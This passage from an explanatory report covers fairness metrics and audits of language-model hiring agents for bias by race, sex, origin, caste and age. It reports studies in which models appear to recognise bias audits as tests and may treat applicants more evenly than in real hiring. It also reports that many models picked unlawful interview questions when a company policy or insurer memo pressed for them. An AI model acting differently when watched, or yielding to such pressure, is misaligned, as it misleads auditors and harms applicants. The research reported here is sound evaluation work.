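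Someone also has to decide which features are job-relevant, and Yu and colleagues accept that this depends on law and social context. They count education as job-relevant, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Having a diploma did not affect whether people could do the work, and the requirement kept out Black employees who had faced discrimination at school.

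Even a relevant feature, such as work experience, can reflect earlier discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The first set had distinctively white names. The second had distinctively Black names and the same spread of work experience. The third had distinctively Black names and only as much experience as Black applicants would have after the discrimination found in an earlier field study. Changing only the names made little difference to the ratings. The résumés with Black names and less experience were rated about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those with white names, although the managers knew about the earlier study and how the gap in experience had arisen. The published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), describes how the gap grows over several rounds of hiring.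 Employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers, who then miss out on the experience that later employers reward.

Even if a characteristic affects an agent's decisions neither directly nor through proxies, the agent can still pass on other people's discrimination. An employer can reasonably reply that it needs someone who can run the payroll now, and disparate-impact law has generally allowed such a requirement if it is job-related.

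### Measures of fairness that conflict

Even with a settled list of relevant features, an employer has to choose what to equalise. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the agent shortlists someone, Y = 1 that the person would do the job well, and Q the qualifications on which the employer wants to compare people. For two groups a and b:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so an impact ratio of 1: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
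- Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates among people with the same qualifications: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Q = q) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Q = q) for every q.
- Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among people who would do the job well: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. An employer who defends a gap in selection rates as job-related is arguing for something closer to conditional demographic parity. Kaya and Bogers (2026) chose the conditional measure for their study of recruiters, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, because selection should depend on qualifications, not gender.

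The measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would do the job well. Suppose 60 of 100 older applicants and 40 of 100 younger ones are suitable for the payroll job, because the older applicants have more experience. Suppose Q shows exactly who is suitable, and the agent shortlists 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones in both groups.

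| | Older | Younger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 48 | 32 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 4 | 6 |
| All shortlisted | 52 | 38 |

Conditional parity and equal opportunity both hold, but the impact ratio is 0.73. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that when both hold, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the pass rates for suitable and unsuitable people. Here the selection rates are 52% and 38%, a gap of (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.14. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the agent passes suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make the agent useless.

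Equal opportunity alone is less strict because it does not limit how many unsuitable people pass. If the agent added 14 unsuitable younger people to the shortlist, bringing the number of younger people to 52, demographic parity and equal opportunity would both hold. But conditional parity would fail, because a third of the unsuitable younger people would pass, compared with a tenth of the unsuitable older ones.

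Employers may care more about how reliable the shortlist is. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes predictive parity in hiring as the requirement that the men an employer hires are as likely to be skilled as the women it hires. In the payroll example, 92% of the older people on the shortlist are suitable but only 84% of the younger ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links these quantities:

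share of unsuitable people who pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of suitable people who pass

Here p is the group's base rate and v is the share of its shortlisted people who are suitable. If v and the pass rate of suitable people are the same in both groups but p differs, the pass rates of unsuitable people must differ. To raise v to 92% in the younger group while passing 80% of its suitable members, the agent could pass only 4.4% of its unsuitable members, compared with 10% in the older group. Chouldechova worked this out during a dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a high-risk label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

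Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration, which means that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% in each group are suitable. They also require that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and likewise unsuitable people. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of suitable people, so in the payroll example:

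40x + 60y = 60 for the older group, and 60x + 40y = 40 for the younger group

Unless prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal, at least one of the three requirements fails. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting the requirements only approximately doesn't avoid the problem. Their result also applies to scores given by people, so a human reviewer is under the same limit.

None of these theorems shows that base rates differ for any particular job, or that an employer's measure of suitability is sound. If managers gave older employees worse appraisals than they deserved, the recorded base rate for that group will be too low. An employer also rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot calculate equal opportunity for a real shortlist without guessing. Garg and colleagues note the same problem with loans a bank never made.

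Equal error rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that one can equalise the false positive rates of Black and white defendants by making predictions for Black defendants barely better than chance, which benefits nobody.

An employer that doesn't know applicants' ages may try to estimate them. In the graduation-year example, it could guess that the 100 people who graduated before 2010 are 40 or over, and be right about 90 of them. Suppose the agent passes 50 people from each guessed group. The impact ratio then appears to be 1.0. But if the 50 with recent degrees are all under 40, and the 50 with older degrees include the ten people whose ages were guessed wrong, then 60 younger and 40 older people have passed, and the true ratio is 0.67. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this kind of failure can occur even when the guess is the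 most probable one given everything in the file.

### A fair final decision after a biased shortlist

As in the example of the 300 payroll applicants, a reviewer who treats two groups alike leaves the agent's impact ratio unchanged. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, the agent forwards 60 men and 40 women, and the reviewer hires 6 of those men and 4 of those women. The ratio is 0.67 before and after the reviewer's decision.

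To hire five women and five men, the reviewer would have to choose 12.5% of the women on the shortlist and 8.3% of the men, a rate 1.5 times as high for women. With only ten jobs, even the four-fifths rule requires equal numbers, because hiring six men and four women would fail it. Deliberately choosing women at a higher rate may be unlawful, depending on the country and the characteristic. Either way, the 460 women whom the agent rejected remain rejected.

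*Fair Pipelines* (2017) models interviews and hiring as two stages. It finds that, under simplifying assumptions, a correction of a given size has the same effect on the final ratio at either stage. But a correction at the hiring stage helps only women who are already on the shortlist.

A single hiring round is also weak evidence about the reviewer, because someone who drew ten names at random from this shortlist would pick five or more women about 36% of the time.

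### When a reviewer could change the result

So far the reviewer has chosen men and women at equal rates, but a real reviewer may not. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve for men and women, and the agent measures it accurately but then marks every woman down by 0.23 standard deviations. This produces the shortlist of 60 men and 40 women. Because the women had to be better to get onto it, they are stronger on average than the men. Who is chosen from the shortlist depends on how the reviewer judges them.

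| How the reviewer chooses ten people | Men hired, on average | Women hired, on average | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rates for men and women | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Highest scores from the agent | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| True ability, judged perfectly | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

A reviewer who could judge ability perfectly would undo the penalty without considering anyone's sex, because the ten best applicants are good enough to reach the shortlist despite the penalty. A reviewer who follows the agent's scores would widen the gap, because the penalty removes a larger share of women at the very top. The example makes correction easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes perfect judgment and an agent whose only fault is a uniform penalty. Still, it shows that a final human decision can correct a biased shortlist if the reviewer has good information that the score does not contain.

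Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, study the opposite case, in which a company requires equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist although fewer women applied. The algorithm does this by lowering the cut-off for women. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's score, women get half of the jobs. If it matches the score exactly, the balanced shortlist does not change who gets hired, because the manager ranks the added women lowest. In simulations based on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms, balancing the shortlist helped less where the algorithm and the managers valued the same things. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that looks for competitive candidates whom the manager would probably overlook. It did better in the simulations, but they did not test it in live hiring.

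Reviewers also have preferences. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked over 4,900 online workers to choose four of eight fictional candidates, whose profiles had randomly assigned male and female names. Showing equal numbers of men and women corrected the gender imbalance in some professions, but for nannies and for obstetricians and gynaecologists, even an extreme over-representation of one gender did not fully remove it. The participants were not recruiters and nobody was hired, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will choose men and women at equal rates.

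A reviewer who searches independently can find people the agent never forwarded. The recruiters whom Kaya and Bogers studied can search the whole CV database after seeing the AI's list. By contrast, the analysts at Barcelona's public employment agency in *Applied and Filtered* (2026) choose the search keywords and then review only the profiles returned. The agency also doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends out a shortlist, so it can't tell whether employers' decisions reduce or widen a gap.

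The remaining option is to read the rejected files. In the example with the penalty, a fair cut-off would have forwarded 50 men and 50 women, so the agent wrongly rejected ten women. A reviewer who reads a random 50 of the 460 rejected women's files would find about one of these ten. But all ten scored just below the cut-off, so a reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring rejected women would find them in the first ten files. This works only because every woman loses the same number of points. A knockout question or an unnecessary language requirement can reject excellent applicants before they receive any score, and then the reviewer may have to read every rejected file.

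## Paired-résumé audits of language models

The agent that marks every woman down by 0.23 standard deviations is hypothetical. To test whether real language models react to an applicant's sex, age or origin, researchers mostly use paired-résumé audits. They give a model two résumés that are identical except for a sign of a protected characteristic, usually the name, and compare the outcomes. A consistent difference must come from that sign.

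### Field experiments on employers

Economists developed paired-résumé audits to test human employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the résumés with distinctively Black names received a callback, and that the rate for distinctively White names was about 3.2 percentage points higher. The impact ratio was therefore 0.67. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that a stronger résumé helped the White-named applicants much more than the Black-named ones.

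In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in favour of White names at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points from the same experiment. A model's gap can be compared with either figure.

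Testing employers is slow because they must not notice that they are being tested. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent four randomly generated résumés to each advertisement over two hiring seasons and kept dedicated email and voice accounts to record who called back. An auditor of a language model can submit the same résumé under two different names, because each request starts afresh. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that their tests cost less than ten dollars per model.

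### The gap in older and newer models

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. Résumés with White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons and those with female-associated names in 11%. Résumés with names associated with Black men fared worst. The 85% figure, which news reports and later papers often repeat, shows how often a preference appeared but not how large it was. Embedding models also only compare texts, whereas the models in newer agents can evaluate a candidate's career and write an assessment.

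Gao and colleagues tested 14 newer models. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was given the role of a hiring manager and one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screening.

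Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because both candidates get the same answer. Only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate advances and the other does not, carry information about the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, there were 1,396 of them. The White-named candidate advanced in 953 and the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the model were indifferent to race, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and each group should win about 698. McNemar's test measures the departure from that even split. With b and c as the two counts:

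(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this number above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so 186 rules chance out.

None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. In the table, a positive figure means that White or male names were favoured, and "n.s." marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Share advanced (race test) | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
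| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
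| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Testing 14 models makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant gap by chance. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the race gaps of Gemini and Grok and the gender gap of Gemma are no longer significant. Seven models still favour Black names and nine still favour women.

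Gaps in percentage points can mislead when overall rates differ this much. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap looks about as large as the human one, but the model advanced 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio is 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the employers in Boston and Chicago. However, it rejected Black-named candidates about 27% more often than White-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only a quarter of candidates, so its 5.80-point gap is much larger relative to its overall rate. It advanced men at about 0.79 times the rate of women, making it the only one of the 14 models to fail the four-fifths rule.

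Names can also affect a model's answers without favoring either group overall. GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable race gap, but it gave different answers to equally qualified résumés in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total and more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. These pairs split almost evenly, with 871 favoring one group and 904 the other. Some of the differences may be random variation in the model's answers, and some may be reactions to particular names.

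Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which teaches models to avoid offensive or biased answers, first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026 fit that explanation, but the study did not test it, and the "before" side of the comparison includes only one model. The study's race figures also combine men and women, which could hide a pattern found in a 2025 audit by An, Huang, Lin and Tai. In that audit, which used about 361,000 résumés, models such as GPT-4o scored Black men lower and Black women higher.

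### Different tasks, different winners

Other audits also found that models favour women when choosing whom to advance. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, showed 22 models two CVs side by side, and all of them favoured the female names across 70 professions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference outside English, in five models given Japanese résumés and instructions. The preference was slightly stronger for finance than for healthcare.

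Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 anonymised résumés, each with a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, which Gao and colleagues also tested, advanced women more often in their study but estimated higher pay for men in this one. An employer that used it for both steps could invite more women and then offer them lower pay than men.

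In the salary test, the women's and men's résumés differed in more than the name, because the women's used words like "understanding" and the men's used words like "technical". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Much of the gap therefore comes from how the résumés describe people, so it isn't purely a reaction to sex. This is still a problem for applicants, who often describe themselves in such terms.

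The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, kept the candidate the same and changed the advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered six models' recommendations for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for candidates who were not White. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the titles could explain part of the effect. The race test used identical titles. All six models were small enough to run on a home computer, and the prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright. If larger models react the same way, a recruiter could introduce bias without mentioning any protected characteristic in the brief.

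An agent also writes text that later steps rely on. According to *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the name on a résumé slightly changes how favourably a model summarises the candidate, and these differences make later decisions less stable. An audit that collects only yes-or-no answers misses the differences in the summaries.

### Origin beyond American race categories

Most audits signal origin with names that Americans read as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Keita and colleagues added Arab and Native American applicants and found that differences between ethnic groups varied from model to model, unlike the gender gap. They also checked whether models recognised the signals. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the Native American versions only 48% of the time, so a small gap for that group may only mean that the model did not recognise the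 signal.

For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through community work and interests. Any effect common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The shortlisting test was less informative because most of the nine models shortlisted everybody.

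Caste is a form of origin that American categories leave out. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested names that signal caste and region on transcripts of Indian job interviews, and neither signal significantly changed the scores from four models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames on résumés for 14 kinds of job. They also found no significant difference overall, but individual scores could be far apart. DeepSeek gave one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name "Rahul Damor", a Scheduled Tribe or Caste surname, and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". In another case, the résumé with the protected surname scored 23 points higher. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases afterwards, so the cases illustrate unstable scoring more than bias against a caste.

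The evidence from India is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. The null results are also limited by sample size. *Invisible Filters* had 400 data points, whereas establishing American gaps of less than one percentage point took 24,024 pairs. A caste gap of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

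*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how 18 models rated applicants for an operations manager's job. Citizens of "non-Western" countries scored 0.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than citizens of "Western" ones. But every profile stated that the applicant could legally work without sponsorship, which a model would have to infer from many real résumés.

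None of these studies tests a Polish, Turkish or Romani name with a European employer, so the woman from Kraków can learn little from them about how an agent in Leeds would treat her origin.

### Age

Researchers have studied age much less than race or sex, although evidence on human employers suggests it deserves as much attention. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020 that found discrimination against older applicants at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

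Age is hard to isolate in a paired-résumé audit. To test gender, an auditor can swap a woman's first name for a man's and leave everything else unchanged. But to make a 52-year-old payroll applicant 20 years younger, the auditor has to move her graduation date and then either remove 20 years of work or compress it into too few years. Removing the work changes her qualifications, and leaving out the dates hides her age. Morla and colleagues left age out of their benchmark, noting that the profile would have to state it, which is a different kind of test from changing a name.

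Chupilkin stated age directly, by putting the word "old" or "young" in front of an otherwise identical description. The "old" applicants scored 0.38 points lower for the job (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.59), though the direction varied between models. This is the clearest recent evidence of an age penalty in a matched hiring test. The penalty is small, and the label is crude, because applicants don't describe themselves as "old" and a model may react to the word's tone as well as to age.

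*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It asked ten models in twelve languages whether they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then asked the same with the groups reversed. Nine models leaned towards older workers, but only weakly, mostly by between 0.1 and 0.6 on a scale from −2 to +2. Under the paper's scoring formula, most of the models rejected both claims, although the paper describes them as endorsing the one in favour of older workers. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged −1.47 on the claim for younger workers and −0.91 on the claim for older ones, and its lean of 0.28 is half the difference. A model that rejects the claim for younger workers more firmly may still score an older applicant's résumé lower.

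Age bias can also differ by sex. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*), found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. They then had ChatGPT write résumés. Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that it produced nearly 40,000, made the women 1.6 years younger on average, gave them less work experience, and rated older men as more qualified. Stanford University (2025) adds that this happened even when the model started from the same information about women and men.

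This differs from a paired audit because the model rated résumés it had written itself. The model may have rated the women lower because it had left experience out of their résumés. The finding is therefore compatible with audits in which women score slightly higher on identical résumés.

In *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, law professor Blackham (2026) posed as a technology employer who wanted "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asked ChatGPT directly what age group to hire. It suggested people aged 21 to 30 and 30 to 45. Some months later it answered "30s–50s". A few questions to one chatbot can't establish a rate of discrimination, but a recruiter might ask similar questions when drafting a brief, and an age range suggested at that point would affect every applicant after it.

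### When the audit produces the gap

Some audits report bias that their own design created. Morla and colleagues found such an error in an earlier draft of their work. A model often gives the same résumé a slightly different score each time, so an auditor needs to know how much variation to expect without any bias. The team had scored each profile under six kinds of name (White, Black and Hispanic, male and female) and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two repeated runs. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which looked like substantial bias.

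But the highest and lowest of six random numbers lie further apart than two random numbers do. If scores vary in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then on average:

- two scores of the same résumé differ by 1.128σ;
- the highest and lowest of six scores differ by 2.534σ.

Dividing the second by the first gives 2.25, so an unbiased model would have produced nearly the whole result. Correcting the comparison to six groups against six repeated runs reduced the number of results above the noise from 32 to 10 out of 40.

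Morla and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the size of the spread. They shuffled the group labels within each set of six résumés 10,000 times and checked whether the real labels produced more consistent differences than the shuffled ones. Of 34 tests across hiring, lending and medical triage, four were significant, all in hiring. In each of the four, White men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one, a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50% of the White men and 64.6% of the Black women. The impact ratio of 0.77 fails the four-fifths rule, but it is based on small counts, 24 advances against 31, from 24 profiles run twice. In a fifth test, which narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest.

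Forcing a model to choose can also create false gaps. Chen and Xiao showed models two résumés and, in one version of the test, forbade ties. The selection rates in that version gave an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, which would be extreme if real. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. When forced to pick between equal résumés, the models had mostly chosen whichever came first.

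The order of two résumés can affect a model's choice even when one candidate is better. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them preferred the weaker résumé when that one came second. The favoured position evidently depends on the model. An auditor can cancel out this effect by presenting each pair in both orders, but an agent usually compares real applicants in only one order. If that order is alphabetical, it could reintroduce bias by origin, because surnames determine each applicant's position.

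Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared the effects of an audit's design, such as the order in which applicants are listed, with demographic bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models released by 2026, which rated applicants singly, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed. None of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups in hiring, lending and triage remained significant after correction. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in the ranking task, though both estimates are too imprecise to say for certain which effect is larger. They also got a false result when a change of wording seemed to make the models treat Black applicants worse. They later noticed that they had given the two groups different applications in that test.

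A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticizes studies for rarely checking this. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by planting artificial disparities in their data. Their method estimated a planted gap of 0.5 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.1 from zero.

### Which findings hold up

These objections don't undermine the main finding of Gao and colleagues, that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White and male names. The study compared two groups, so the correction factor is exactly 1. The models judged each candidate separately, so candidate order and tie-breaking could not affect the results. Random variation in the answers adds discordant pairs equally on both sides, which can hide a gap but not create one.

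Several newer models show real reversed gaps, but these are small. The median race gap across the 13 later models is 0.6 points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for the same kind of yes-or-no hiring decision and measured a gap of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval within half a point of zero. The two studies share one model, Qwen3.5-397B, but Vohra and Ravikiran report only the average over their five models. They also used just 12 base résumés. Both studies make it unlikely that the old gap of two points or more in favour of White names persists in newer models, at least on short prompts. Gaps may be larger with more detailed prompts. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

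Chupilkin's headline finding is weaker as a claim about race and sex. White men without degrees ranked lowest or second lowest among eight groups in 46 of 54 combinations of model and task, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But in hiring, the degree accounts for 2.13 of the 3.66 points by which they trail Black women with degrees, and employers are often allowed to consider degrees. Race accounts for 1.14 points and sex for 0.37.

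### From a test prompt to a real hiring process

Employers in the field experiments believed they were answering real people, but language models may detect that an audit is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of answers, the models called it a test of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. A model that detects a test may treat people more evenly than it does in real hiring, so audits that show matched résumés side by side, or use labels such as "old Black woman", could understate bias.

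The test prompts are also far simpler than a commercial agent's. Gao and colleagues gave their models the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, and a tidy candidate profile. A vendor adds its own instructions, the recruiter's criteria and a résumé parser, any of which can widen or narrow a gap between groups. Vendors seldom give the access needed to test their products directly.

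Real applicants do not come in identical pairs. An audit that holds language constant cannot detect the effect of a proxy such as a native-English requirement. Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Morla and colleagues found that models infer both race and social class from the same names, so a gap in results may partly reflect class.

An audit also measures only the model's answer, and the effect of a score gap on real hiring depends on the cut-off. Applicants in Chupilkin's hiring test averaged almost 95 points out of 100. If an agent invited everyone above 70, a penalty of 0.38 points for being "old" would rarely change who was invited. If it forwarded only the ten highest-scoring applicants out of 500, and dozens were within a point of each other, the same penalty could decide who reaches the reviewer.

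## Tests of the guardrails themselves

Paired-résumé audits mostly test a model on its own. A commercial hiring agent adds guardrails, such as a standing instruction to obey the law or software that strips names from résumés. If a model treats groups differently, how much of that difference affects real applicants depends on how well the guardrails work.

The simplest test would be to type unlawful instructions such as "only people under 35", "only men" or "no foreigners" into the briefs of several commercial agents and count how often each one complies. There is no known systematic test of this kind, so LinkedIn's restriction on discriminatory instructions has no published failure rate. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes sample instructions that tell an HR assistant to refuse to "simulate biased screening" and never to provide "discriminatory filtering". Such rules are easy to write into a prompt,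 but they can fail when a user presses the agent to break them.

The closest thing to a direct test on age is still Blackham's informal trial, in which ChatGPT suggested age groups for a technology employer to hire. The chatbot also offered to draft the job advertisement. Although Blackham had not told it to exclude anyone, its draft contained phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective", which probably discourage older people from applying.

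### Unlawful interview questions under pressure

Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, measured something close to obedience to unlawful requests. They gave models a bank of 200 interview questions and asked them to pick 25 for a job interview. Fifty of the questions are unlawful under US federal law, such as "What are your childcare arrangements?" They took these from EEOC guidance and matched each to a statute or regulation. Nine US attorneys who checked the bank agreed with 97.7% of the "lawful" labels and 86.7% of the "unlawful" ones. Much of their disagreement was about whether asking a question is itself a violation or only evidence that the employer meant to discriminate.

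Each of the 18 models played a hiring manager at a company with 50 employees. The prompt contained one of seven levels of context:

1. The job title.
2. The title and six typical duties.
3. The title, the duties and a working condition, such as standing for eight to ten hours.
4. All of that, plus a memo from a hiring manager who wants to know about candidates' home situation and health.
5. Level 3 plus a memo from a senior operations executive who knows the hiring guidelines and sets them aside.
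6. Level 3 plus a company policy that lists areas every interviewer must assess.
7. Level 3 plus a demand from the company's insurer that candidates have no pre-existing conditions.

Levels 4 to 7 each add a single document to level 3, so they are four separate kinds of pressure. The team ran each level without a legal reminder and with each of three versions of the reminder. With 20 jobs and five repetitions, the main experiment had 50,400 trials.

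Without a reminder, no model chose unlawful questions more than 6.6% of the time at the first three levels. Under the policy or insurance memo, the worst models exceeded 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0% with the job duties to 63.4% with the company policy. A model that picked at random would score 25%, so a rate this high means the model was choosing unlawful questions because the policy called for that information. Nghiem and colleagues suppressed this model's reasoning to make the models comparable, so an employer who leaves reasoning on might see a different rate.

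The models differed widely. Under the insurance memo, GPT-4o-mini chose unlawful questions 41.7% of the time, the later GPT-4.1-mini 28.6%, GPT-5.4 0.6%, and GPT-5.4's smaller version 2.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase under pressure. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally did better than older ones, but larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a lower rate than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Part of that gap may come from the test's counting method. Counting only answers with exactly 25 questions lowers Sonnet's average rate from 2.47% to 0.10%, perhaps because Sonnet sometimes listed unlawful questions in order to decline them.

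A model's good behaviour without pressure was a poor guide to its behaviour under pressure. The correlation between a model's rate at level 3 and its largest later increase was weak and not statistically significant. An employer who tests an agent with an ordinary job description therefore learns little about what it will do once someone uploads a bad company policy.

The legal reminder was either a general instruction of about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), a strong instruction of about 93 tokens that names the relevant laws, or about 1,700 tokens of legal text. The table shows the median drop in the share of unlawful questions across the 18 models, in percentage points.

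| Pressure | General reminder | Strong reminder | Full legal text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring manager's memo | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Senior executive's memo | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Company policy | 5.72 | 10.59 | 10.91 |
| Insurer's demand | 5.61 | 7.53 | 6.86 |

The medians are modest partly because several models had little room to improve. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strong reminder cut the average over the four kinds of pressure from 36.9% to 1.2%. Adding the full text helped very little more, which suggests that the models already had the information about the rules and mainly lacked an instruction to apply them.

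Nghiem and colleagues also gave the task to HR professionals with experience of hiring or interviewing, in groups of 34 to 41. When they had only the job duties, 1.20% of the questions they chose were unlawful. Under the company policy the rate rose to 11.63%, and the strong reminder brought it down to 1.89%. So employer pressure affects people as well, and the same few sentences largely undo its effect. Under the policy, half of the 18 models chose unlawful questions more often than the professionals did, and six exceeded 20%.

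These figures are weaker evidence about age, sex and origin than the headline rates suggest. The bank has no questions about age. Only 18 of the 50 unlawful items concern sex, marital status, pregnancy, race, colour or national origin, while the other 32 cover disability, religion and genetic information. Under pressure, the models chose disability and genetic questions about three times as often as questions on race or colour, which is consistent with memos that ask about health. HireWatch also tests only the interview questions, so it does not show whether a model that declines to ask about a candidate's children would still reject her, or whether one that asks would treat the answer fairly.

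### What de-identified résumés still reveal

De-identification software deletes identifying details or replaces them with placeholders before the model reads anything about the candidate.

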